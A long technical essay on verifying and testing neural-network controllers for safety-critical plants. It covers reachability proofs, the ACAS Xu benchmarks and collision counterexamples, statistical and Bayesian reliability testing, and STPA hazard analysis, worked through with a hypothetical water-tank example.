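| After 1 minute | 7 to 7.5 m | 6.5 to 8 m |
| After 2 minutes | 7.5 to 7.75 m | 6.5 to 8.75 m |

The true range halves every minute, while the computed range grows by half. After two minutes the analysis reports a possible overflow that cannot happen. If the verifier cuts the starting range into ten pieces and follows each separately, the highest computed level after two minutes is 7.85 m and the false alarm disappears, but this takes ten times the computation. In a plant with six state variables, cutting each range into ten would give a million boxes.

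A failed closed-loop proof therefore does not show that the controller is unsafe. Closed-loop safety is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm can settle every case. ARCH-COMP, another yearly competition, compares tools on closed-loop problems. Kresse and colleagues report that no entry in 2025 could certify the full starting region for a spacecraft docking task, although the specification covered only 40 control steps.

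Engineers can avoid accumulating error by proving a property of a single step. They look for a safety certificate, a function that marks out a region that contains no unsafe states and that the plant cannot leave in one step. A plant that starts inside the region therefore stays there. VNN-COMP included 12 such problems with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all of them. However, engineers must first find the certificate, usually by training a second network.

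### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When verification fails, blocking the last action before the accident can be too late, because a car may already be too close to stop. Retraining the network may introduce new failures elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, a method that uses the failed proof to find a small change to the controller. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each.

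ReachECO follows the reachable states forward until some of them could become unsafe. It then searches for a different action that keeps the plant safe from that point. If none exists, it goes back one control step and searches for an earlier change. Once it has a safe continuation for every failure, a solver chooses one action for each affected cell so that the changes do not conflict. The method then repeats the verification on the patched controller.

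| Task | Controllers certified | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 5 of 5 | about 13% | about 19 seconds |
| Docking a spacecraft | 3 of 3 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steering past two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

For the car-following figures, Kresse and colleagues gave ReachECO only the definition of a collision and let it try full braking as the alternative action. They also retrained conventional networks for that task with a reward based on a temporal-logic specification, but none was completely safe, even in simulation.

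Kresse and colleagues succeeded on all nine tasks, which is encouraging, but the tasks have few state variables and the controllers were trained to be a relatively easy kind to verify. The docking result covers a larger starting region than the 2025 competition did, although the competition's own controller remains uncertified.

Verification can find possible failures that testing misses. In the obstacle task, the original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three control steps. Some of the repaired cells lie in regions that the simulated runs rarely visited. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether those cells contained rare accidents or whether the enclosing boxes were too large.

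ReachECO takes the definition of "unsafe" and the plant model as given. The car-following certificates hold for unlimited time, but only while the car in front keeps a constant speed, so they don't apply if it brakes. For the tank, a method that defined "unsafe" as a reading above 8.0 m would find nothing to repair.

### ACAS Xu: ten properties and a collision

The best-studied example of neural-network verification is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed a very large table of advice. Researchers then compressed the table by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Each network takes five inputs, which describe the distance between the two aircraft, their angles and their speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude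 determine which network runs. The output is one of five pieces of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver for such networks in *Reluplex* (2017) and tried it on ten properties of the prototype. The solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as a sound and complete method that solves the linear constraints first and deals with the ReLUs only as needed.

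The ten properties have since become a standard benchmark. The competition checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

Even if all 186 had held, the aircraft could still have collided. One property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A controller could satisfy this by alternating between strong left and strong right turns every second, and the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. The property is therefore a faulty specification of collision avoidance by the main test. The other nine properties also constrain single outputs of a network and leave out how the aircraft moves.

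Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked for collisions directly. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 ft of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

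The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each run of a network, so the verifier can run the networks on a finite list of inputs instead of analysing individual neurons. It works backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, to check whether any path leads back to a start outside the system's range of about 60,760 ft. If it finds one, it replays the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

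Bak and Tran divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute. The original networks also failed in these encounters. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but the slow aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving clear when the system commands a turn that brings the aircraft back into danger. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as one input angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

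For the slow aircraft, the system would probably need to act at a greater range, and no property of the existing networks' outputs could ensure that. The case of the intruder from behind shows that a system can reduce the total number of collisions, the usual measure of success, while causing some that would not have happened without it.

Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters at a shared altitude. About 1 in 88,000 was unsafe, always with the protected aircraft flying slower than 453 ft/s. Working backwards, they found an unsafe encounter at 882 ft/s. Random simulation therefore revealed the common failures but not the full range of speeds at which failures occur.

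For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, Bak and Tran proved in about half an hour that the system is safe when its inputs are rounded. The proof would apply to a product that rounded its inputs in the same way, which makes rounding attractive for certification, but it does not cover the original networks.

These results do not show that the ACAS Xu system now in development is unsafe, because they concern a neural compression of an early prototype. Katz and colleagues used the ten properties to evaluate a solver, and for that purpose the set did not need to be complete. Its incompleteness would be a flaw if a developer offered the 139 proofs as evidence that aircraft will not collide.

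### What a proof leaves open

Suppose a tool reports that a controller can never reach an unsafe state. On sound hardware, the controller can still cause the harm only if at least one of four things is wrong: the property, the plant model, the tool or the match between the verified network and the deployed code. So

chance that the harm is still possible ≤ p_property + p_model + p_tool + p_code.

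The bound holds even if the four errors are related. The probabilities are degrees of belief, so their sum is not a failure rate. The sum is an upper limit on the probability of imperfection that Littlewood and Rushby need for their simple second channel.

The figures below are invented, but the proportions seem plausible for a small controller.

| What could be wrong | Chance | How engineers could reduce it |
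|---|---|---|
| The property does not capture the intent | 5% | Derive it from the harm and have operators review example runs |
| The plant model leaves something out | 3% | Compare it with measurements from the plant |
| The deployed code differs from the verified network | 0.5% | Verify the exact version and number format in use |
| The tool reports a false proof | 0.1% | Check the proof with separate software |

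The total is 8.6%. A perfect tool would reduce it only to 8.5%, while halving the doubt about the property would reduce it to 6.1%.

The verification tool itself can still be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, did so 94 times. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck, in second place, had no recorded errors, although its developers wrote it in two months largely with an AI coding assistant.

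These counts probably miss some false proofs. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they usually discover a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. They would not notice a mistake that all the tools made. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence if they share code, and one entry in the competition uses the winner's library for computing bounds. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

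A property proved for a network may fail in the deployed code because of rounding. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so two implementations of one network can give slightly different outputs. Near the limit, one may satisfy the property while the other breaks it. For this reason, the competition runs counterexamples on one fixed software version. Engineers can leave a margin, for example by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. Kresse and colleagues' controllers largely avoid the problem because each can be represented exactly as a digital circuit.

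Plant models often fail because of simplifications that look harmless. Bak and Tran's proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,200 ft/s could pass through the whole danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but the published proof does not include this extension.

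### Two proofs about the tank

Suppose the tank's engineers model a fill using only the gauge reading. In the model, the reading rises while the valve is open, the network stops the fill at 8.0 m, and the valve closes at once. A verifier easily proves that the reading never exceeds 8.0 m. The proof is correct, but hot fills still overflow because the actual level is higher than the reading.

Now suppose they define "unsafe" as water above the rim at 8.2 m. They have to model the depth h, and since the network receives only the reading, they also have to write down how the reading depends on depth:

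reading = density × h / 1,000.

If they fix the density at 1,000 kg/m³, the proof succeeds again but the tank still overflows, because the oversight is now in the plant model instead of the property. The proof fails if they let the density vary from 958 to 1,000 kg/m³. The verifier then returns a counterexample in which the density is 958 kg/m³, the depth is 8.2 m, the reading is 7.86 m, and the network keeps filling the tank.

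Branch-and-bound can then locate where the fault begins. For any range of densities, the greatest depth before the network stops the fill is 8,000 divided by the lowest density, which is 8.35 m for the whole range. If the verifier splits the range at 979 kg/m³, the greatest depth in the upper half is 8.17 m, so the network is safe there. Further splits of the lower half converge on the known boundary at about 976 kg/m³ (74 °C). The verifier has then found the entire failure region, including temperatures that nobody tested.

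Somebody still had to let the density vary in the model. Defining the hazard as water over the rim helps because the engineers must then write the conversion formula, which contains the density. If they also had to replace every constant in the plant model with a range unless they could justify fixing it, this rule would lead them to the fault even if nobody had thought of hot water. The rule would not help with an effect that is missing from the model, such as a layer of foam so light that the gauge hardly registers it.

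The property language can also discourage engineers from describing the physical hazard. In one competition problem on power grids, the developers had to build the equations for the grid's limits into the network because the standard property language had no trigonometric functions. The older version also did not support linear arithmetic constraints. A limit on a single gauge reading is easier to write in such a language than a limit on depth at an unknown density. The 2026 version supports nonlinear operations, and every problem set in the main track was available in that version.

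If the engineers leave the network as it is, they still need to know how often fills land in the failure region, which they can learn only from evidence about real use.

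## Estimating failure probability from tests

The simplest way to estimate a controller's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is to test it on many demands like those it will receive in use and count the failures. For a good controller, the count is usually zero. A count of zero limits how large the pfd could plausibly be, but it does not prove that the pfd is zero.

### How many demands without a failure

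A controller with pfd p gets one demand right with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose engineers want a test that would catch a controller with pfd p or worse at least 95% of the time. Such a controller must then have at most a 5% chance of surviving all n demands. For any confidence level C,

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.0001 (the edge of the SIL 4 band) and C = 0.95, n is 29,956. When p is small, n is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Engineers who decide in advance to accept one failure need about 4.7/p demands at 95% confidence, or 47,400 here.

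The 95% is the test's confidence level, not the chance that a controller that passes has a failure probability below 0.0001. That chance also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

For the tank, 1 in 2,000 fills is hot, so p is 0.0005 and n is 5,990. A sample of 5,990 fills from real use has a 95% chance of including at least one hot fill, and anyone who measures the true level will see the overflow. A plant that fills the tank ten times a day takes 20 months to reach that number, and a plant that fills it once a week takes 115 years. If the engineers instead run 29,956 realistic fills in a simulator, about 15 will overflow. If the tests check only the gauge, the engineers will count none of these overflows and will claim a pfd below 0.0001.

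### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation has four premises. A specification fault can break three of them, and retraining breaks the other.

| Premise | Effect of a specification fault | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The tests follow the real demand profile | People who never thought of hot water leave it out of the tests | Usually none, unless the new network changes the level at which later fills start |
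| The demands are independent | The trigger may come in runs, such as a day of cleaning with hot water | None |
| The oracle is correct | The oracle may contain the same mistake as the reward | None |
| The controller stays the same | None | The new network has its own failure region |

If tests are not independent, they can be much less likely to include a rare condition. Suppose hot fills come ten in a row, with one such run in every 20,000 fills on average. Hot fills still make up 1 in 2,000 of the total, but 5,990 consecutive fills now have only a 26% chance of including any. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the Bayesian methods described below to tests that may be linked in this way.

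Retraining can make an old test record misleading even when the specification does not change. For example, a perfect record from the early tank network, which kept a 20 cm margin, is no evidence that its more precise successor is safe.

Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for such cars, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers. Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Any change to the code during those miles invalidates the record.

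### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

A commonly quoted limit for civil aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure would be ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one system running, or 114 years with 10,000 running at once.

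Repairing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement is unlikely to shorten testing enough, because the remaining faults take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the last fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. The running time needed was 22 times the mean time to failure when that mean reached 289 units, and 70 times when it reached 1,054 units.

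Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should conclude from a perfect record. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another thousand without failure, and a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

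Evidence about the development process does not make up for what tests cannot show. If a company's method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the observer started with no prior opinion of the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with tests gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

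A system that rarely has to act takes less time to test if engineers can simulate its inputs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each simulated input takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that handles one input a month needs 16 days. They doubt that this helps in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to simulate and somebody has to judge whether each answer is right.

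The tank is a slow system. Simulating 29,956 fills at a tenth of a second each would take 50 minutes. This would give the engineers plenty of tests, but the result would depend on whether their simulator included hot water and measured its depth.

### Starting from a cautious belief

A Bayesian assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd, and updates it with the test results. A strong prior reduces the number of tests needed, but few assessors can justify a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only a few probabilities that they can defend. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the method then uses the prior that gives the least support to the claim among all those consistent with these probabilities.

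Suppose an assessor gives a probability θ that the controller has no failure region at all, and will not say anything about the remaining 1 − θ. She wants to claim that the pfd is at most p. The worst place for the remaining belief is just above p. If it were lower, the claim would be true, and if it were higher, the tests would be more likely to expose the controller. After n demands without a failure, her confidence in the claim is therefore at least

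θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

The table gives the number of demands she needs for 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001.

| Belief before testing that the controller never fails | Demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,400 |
| 50% | about 29,400 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

A prior of 90% cuts the testing required by the standard formula by three-quarters. With less testing, a controller with a pfd just above 0.0001 has a 47% chance of passing instead of 5%.

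*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a variant of this reasoning for self-driving cars whose design gives strong reasons to expect safety. A later study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), compares a requirement of 69 million miles with the usual 275 million. The formula above gives 69 million for an assessor who is 90% sure before any driving. The same study considers a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, allowing for some deaths during the test. Every method in the study still required an impractical number of miles.

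*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) examines the claim that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly with a probability of about 99%. To support this claim, an assessor who considers every probability of failure on demand from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure.

Now suppose she keeps only three probabilities from that prior: 0.000001 that the pfd is at most 0.000001, 0.000099 that it is between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and 0.9999 that it is higher than 0.0001. If she doesn't specify how the probability is spread within each range, she needs 46,861 demands, about ten times as many as with the full prior.

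The increase comes from the worst-case prior. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, this prior puts the entire 0.9999 at a pfd of about 0.00024. Software with that pfd has a 1.1% chance of failing in the next 46 demands, slightly more than the claim allows. Much worse software would be far less likely to pass the tests, and much better software would meet the claim.

After testers find a failure and repair its cause, it is more cautious to keep the whole test record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that shows this. With one failure, the assessor with the uniform prior needs 9,229 demands in total and the conservative assessor needs 52,320. An assessor who had stated only a probability that the software is perfect could not make any claim after a failure, however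 many successes followed. To avoid this, she must also have assigned some probability beforehand to the software being very reliable but not perfect.

The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the assessor leaves unspecified, but it uses her stated beliefs unchanged. Suppose she is 90% sure of the tank's controller because of a review and a proof that both assume cold water. Her belief then has the same flaw as the earlier assessor's trust in the pressure-based monitor. A specification fault can therefore make the prior too optimistic even when the test oracle is correct.

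### Making rare demands common

Simulators let engineers choose demands instead of waiting for them. If they choose more of the dangerous ones, they see more failures, but the raw failure rate is then too high. Importance sampling corrects for this with weights. Let Q(x) be the chance of demand x in real use, G(x) its chance in the tests, and w(x) 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. After n tests,

estimated pfd = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × Q(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ).

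Suppose the tank's engineers make half of their test fills hot. A hot fill then has a weight of (1/2,000)/(1/2), or 0.001, and a cold fill has a weight of about 2. In 100 tests, about 50 are hot and all of those overflow, so the estimated probability of overflow is 50 × 0.001/100, or 0.0005. If the hot fills are chosen at random, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 200,000 fills to be as precise.

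To do this, the engineers had to know that temperature mattered. They also had to know how often a fill is hot. The simulator shows only what happens on a hot fill, so the figure of 1 in 2,000 comes from plant records. Any error in that figure leads to an error in the estimate.

The method can also miss a failure that the engineers did not anticipate. Suppose the tank also overflows on 1 cold fill in 1,000, when the flow surges, so that its true pfd is about 0.0015. The 50 cold tests have only a 5% chance of including a surge. In the other 95% of cases, the engineers would report 0.0005 with a small standard error and have no sign that they had missed two-thirds of the risk.

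Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures. The learner controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or sensor noise. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less probable disturbances, so it learns to look for the most probable route to an accident. Researchers developed the method on the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, which includes ACAS Xu. More recently, Dynasto has used a related approach to train opponents for driving systems.

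The usual penalty for a disturbance is the negative logarithm of its probability. In the tank, the penalty is 7.6 for a hot fill and 12.7 for the random failure of two channels, so the learner would select the hot fill. It could do this only if the engineers had included temperature among the disturbances and defined failure by depth. The search finds a likely accident but does not estimate the probability of failure, because it does not measure how many other failures exist.

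A learned failure predictor is a second network that predicts which demands will cause the controller to fail. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried this on a simulated car trained to brake for an obstacle 100 m away. The road had a patch whose size, position and friction varied. They trained the predictor on crashes from the later part of the controller's training. To find new crashes, they drew many starting conditions, scored them with the predictor, and simulated only the one with the highest score. They also fitted a Gaussian mixture to the starting conditions of past crashes and sampled new tests from it.

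| Search method | Average simulated runs to find a crash, over ten crashes |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 30,298 |
| Failure predictor | 24 |
| Mixture of past crashes | 6 |

Random sampling took from 518 to 131,188 runs to find a crash. In a longer comparison over 100 crashes, it averaged 22,252 runs per crash. At that rate, developers who tested the controller for 15,000 runs, as many as they had used to train it, would have about an even chance of seeing no crash.

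The search selects tests that are likely to end in a crash, so finding one in six runs does not mean that the car crashes once in six runs. To estimate a pfd from these tests, the developers would have to weight them as in importance sampling, but Vardhan and Sztipanovits report only the speed of the search. The quality of their predictor also varied a lot, because a controller does not improve steadily during training and crashes from earlier in training can become irrelevant.

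Training history is a poor guide to specification faults. The tank's training record counts only readings above 8.0 m as failures, so a predictor trained on it would steer the search away from hot fills, as the gauge-based robustness score does. Vardhan and Sztipanovits suggest adding examples from experts and real-world statistics to the mixture, which could correct the predictor if they included a hot flood.

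### Bounding the worst runs

Counting failures ignores how close the successful runs came to failing. The robustness score from temporal logic measures that margin. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) showed how to bound the score's worst values from sampled runs. They treat the controller and plant as a black box, so their method applies to networks of any size.

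They define the cost Z of a run as minus its robustness score, which makes a positive cost a violation. The value-at-risk at level β is the smallest cost that a run stays at or below with probability β. Engineers simulate N independent runs, sort the costs, and read off the cost at a slightly higher level, β + c, where

c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value-at-risk at level β is no higher than that cost.

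Suppose the tank's engineers simulate 10,000 fills, with cold and near-boiling fills in their real proportions, and score them by the property "the water is at most 8.15 m deep". Cold fills score 0.15 and near-boiling fills score −0.05. For β = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, c is 0.034, so the engineers use the score that 98.4% of the simulated fills reach or exceed, which is 0.15. They can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of fills keep 15 cm of margin. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that near-boiling fills, which are only 0.05% of the total, exceed the limit by 5 cm.

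To cover the worst 1 fill in 2,000, the engineers need β = 0.9995 and therefore c ≤ 0.0005, which takes about 81 million runs. The failure-counting formula requires only 5,990 runs for the same pfd. Cleaveland and colleagues' bound requires more because it has to hold at every level at once, which makes it loose at the extremes. It is better suited to moderate levels, where it shows how much margin most runs have.

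Engineers can also use the conditional value-at-risk, which averages the outcomes in a chosen tail of the worst cases. For the tank's worst 5% of fills, the average score is 0.148 instead of 0.15, because only one in a hundred of those fills is hot. A serious fault can therefore have little effect on the result if its trigger is much rarer than the chosen tail.

Cleaveland and colleagues also give a rule for moving from a simulator to the real system. If the two never differ by more than Δ at any moment of a run, then

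risk of the real system ≤ risk in the simulator + Δ.

In tests of the approach on controllers for a small racing car in a hallway and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, controllers with lower risk in the simple model tended to do better in the more realistic one.

If the tank's simulator models only cold water, its risk is −0.15. A real hot fill rises 0.20 m higher than the simulated one before it spills over the rim, so Δ is at least 0.20 and the bound becomes 0.05. This positive value correctly indicates that the real tank can violate its property. But engineers who compared the simulator with the real tank only on cold fills would find a Δ close to zero and get no warning.

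### Scoring each prediction by its nearness to training data

Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory also describe a method called DARE, which judges a network one prediction at a time. It assumes that a network is reliable where it has plenty of similar training examples. For an input x′ and the network's prediction y′, the score is

r = Q_X × (1/N) × Σ K((x′, y′), (xᵢ, yᵢ)).

Q_X measures how well the network performs on its training data. The sum runs over N nearby training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ. K is 1 when the new case matches an example exactly and falls towards 0 as the two move apart.

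The user sets an interpolation length ℓ for each quantity. In the default version, if the new case differs from an example by dᵢ in each quantity i,

K = 0.2^(2s), where s = √( Σ (dᵢ/ℓᵢ)² ).

K is 0.2 at a distance of half an interpolation length. The comparison includes the prediction as well as the inputs, so the score is low if a familiar input leads to a prediction unlike any nearby training target.

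The Idaho team tested DARE on a simulation of EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor. In each simulated accident, one of two coolant pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. A network uses the coolant flow and the temperature above the core to estimate the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which instruments generally cannot measure. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 10 °C of the simulated value.

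The training set had 125 accidents. Each of three test sets had 255 accidents and 510,000 predictions. DARE compared each prediction with three training examples and accepted it if the score was at least 0.5. The researchers set Q_X to 1, so the scores measure only nearness.

| Test set | Wrong predictions without DARE | Predictions that DARE accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
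| Similar to training | 16% | 75% | 0 |
| Includes hotter fuel | 21% | 32% | 0 |
| Cooler fuel | 24% | 41% | 0 |

DARE rejected every wrong prediction, but it also rejected many correct ones, including 11% in the similar set and 46% in the cooler set. The figures for the hotter set conflict, so its share is unclear. DARE also rejected every wrong prediction when the researchers made a temperature sensor drift by 0.1 °C a second. It needed cautious settings to achieve these results. When the researchers chose the interpolation lengths that worked best on the training set, DARE accepted about 500 wrong predictions from the similar test set.

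Shorthill and colleagues call r the probability that the network achieves its intended function on that input, but their results do not support that interpretation. DARE accepted about 755,000 predictions with r of 0.5 or more, and all of them were correct. The value of r also depends on lengths that the user chooses. For one simulated accident, DARE rejected 32% of correct predictions when these lengths were 5 units and 10% when they were 20, although the network was the same.

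The Idaho team also suggests estimating overall reliability by averaging the scores over many inputs, but acknowledges that this estimate may be incomplete. An average nearness of 0.95 would imply a pfd of at least 0.05. With an interpolation length of 20 °C, supporting a pfd of 0.0001 would require a typical input to lie within about 0.0006 °C of its training examples. DARE is more useful for deciding during operation whether to accept a prediction or hand over to a backup, which is the use the team recommends.

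DARE also assumes, as Shorthill and colleagues state, that the developers have confirmed that the training targets express the intended function. A specification fault in the targets breaks this assumption. Suppose the tank's developers replace the gauge's electronics with a network that estimates depth, and train it on recorded fills. The table shows four versions of this network when the water in a new fill, at 95 °C, reaches the rim. The versions without hot training data were trained only on fills at 25 °C or below. The interpolation length for temperature is 20 °C.

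| Network's inputs | Hot fills in training | Training target | DARE score | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | No | Cold-water formula | About 1 | 34 cm too low |
| Pressure and temperature | No | Cold-water formula | About 0.00001 | Unreliable, and DARE rejects it |
| Pressure and temperature | Yes | Cold-water formula | About 1 | 34 cm too low |
| Pressure and temperature | Yes | Dipstick reading | About 1 | Correct |

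When the network has a thermometer, DARE detects the missing hot fills because their temperature is far from any in the training set. Adding hot fills to that set with targets from the cold-water formula removes the warning but does not correct the estimate. The network reproduces the wrong depth it was trained on, so its training performance and nearness are both perfect. Finding the error requires comparing the targets with a depth measurement that does not use the formula.

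## Putting specification faults into a risk model

Analysts can add a specification fault to a fault tree only after somebody has thought of it, and they usually build the tree by starting from parts that break. For the tank's gauge, an engineer would list a blocked pressure port, a cut wire and a drifting sensor, and look up a failure rate for each. The engineer would not list hot water, because the gauge still measures pressure correctly when the water is hot.

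### From losses to unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the accident instead. The analyst treats an accident as a failure to control the plant, which can happen while every part works. There are four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses.
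2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask of each command when it would lead to a hazard to withhold it, give it, mistime it or hold it for the wrong duration. Each answer is an unsafe control action.
4. Work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

Chen, Dinh and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning behind the third step in *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis*. In their view, software never truly fails, because it still conforms to its requirements when it does something undesirable. A control action therefore counts as unsafe if it leads to a hazard, even if no requirement forbids it.

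The tank's losses include scalded workers, a flooded building and a broken pump. The hazards are water above the rim and too little water for the pump. The table applies the third and fourth steps to the command "stop filling".

| How the command is wrong | Unsafe control action | A causal scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | No stop signal as the water nears the rim | Hot water makes the gauge read low |
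| Given in the wrong context | A stop signal when the pump is about to run dry | No requirement sets a minimum level |
| Mistimed | A stop signal that comes too late on a slow fill | The simulator rarely produced slow fills |
| Wrong duration | A stop signal that ends before the valve has closed | The reading dips as the water settles |

The first two scenarios are specification faults, and no part breaks in any of the four. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the STPA handbook groups causes under unsafe controller behaviour and inadequate feedback or other inputs. The second group leads the analyst to ask how water could reach the rim while the gauge still read less than 8.0 m. Anyone who knows how the gauge works will soon think of density, but an engineer who believes that it measures depth directly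 may list only broken gauges. STPA therefore cannot guarantee that the analyst will find the right answer, even though it leads to the right question.

### STPA applied to two learned controllers

Engineers cannot trace a neural network's command to a particular module the way they can with a conventional controller. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA by dividing the mission into phases and testing the trained policy separately on each. They vary conditions such as wind and sensor noise over a grid and look for those that correlate with unsafe behaviour. The results guide changes to the reward and training, or limits on where the controller may operate.

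Their example is a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and drop its package within 0.5 m of the target. They trained it for 20 million steps and report results for one phase, flying past an obstacle. With a single tree and no wind, the drone succeeded in all 20 runs. The success rate was 95% in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. They attributed most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength.

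The runs without wind had a different problem. Some counted as successes even though the drone came within 0.25 m of the tree, because success was defined as reaching the other side. The success rate alone would not have shown this hazard, which the team had listed at the start. Senczyszyn and colleagues then changed the reward to penalize flying too close to the tree and added training stages with increasing wind. They do not report how the retrained drone performed.

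Their results do not support their further conclusion that the original policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. The drone broke the separation rule with no wind, and even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. The grid is also limited to what somebody chooses to put on it. The team listed noise, a blocked view and delay as sensor problems, so a gauge that always reads 4% low in nearly boiling water would need a separate entry.

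*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a system that had not yet been built, using a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind a human-piloted lead aircraft. A run-time assurance filter changes the network's commands as little as it can to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the permitted airspace. A second monitor tracks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

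The analysis showed that the design needed more signals between the crew, the network and the filter, including a report of the network's status. It also needed a check before each test that the aircraft was starting far enough from the lead aircraft and the airspace boundary for the filter to keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues also recorded a previously unstated assumption that the safety pilot would be flying whenever the crew changed the boundary.

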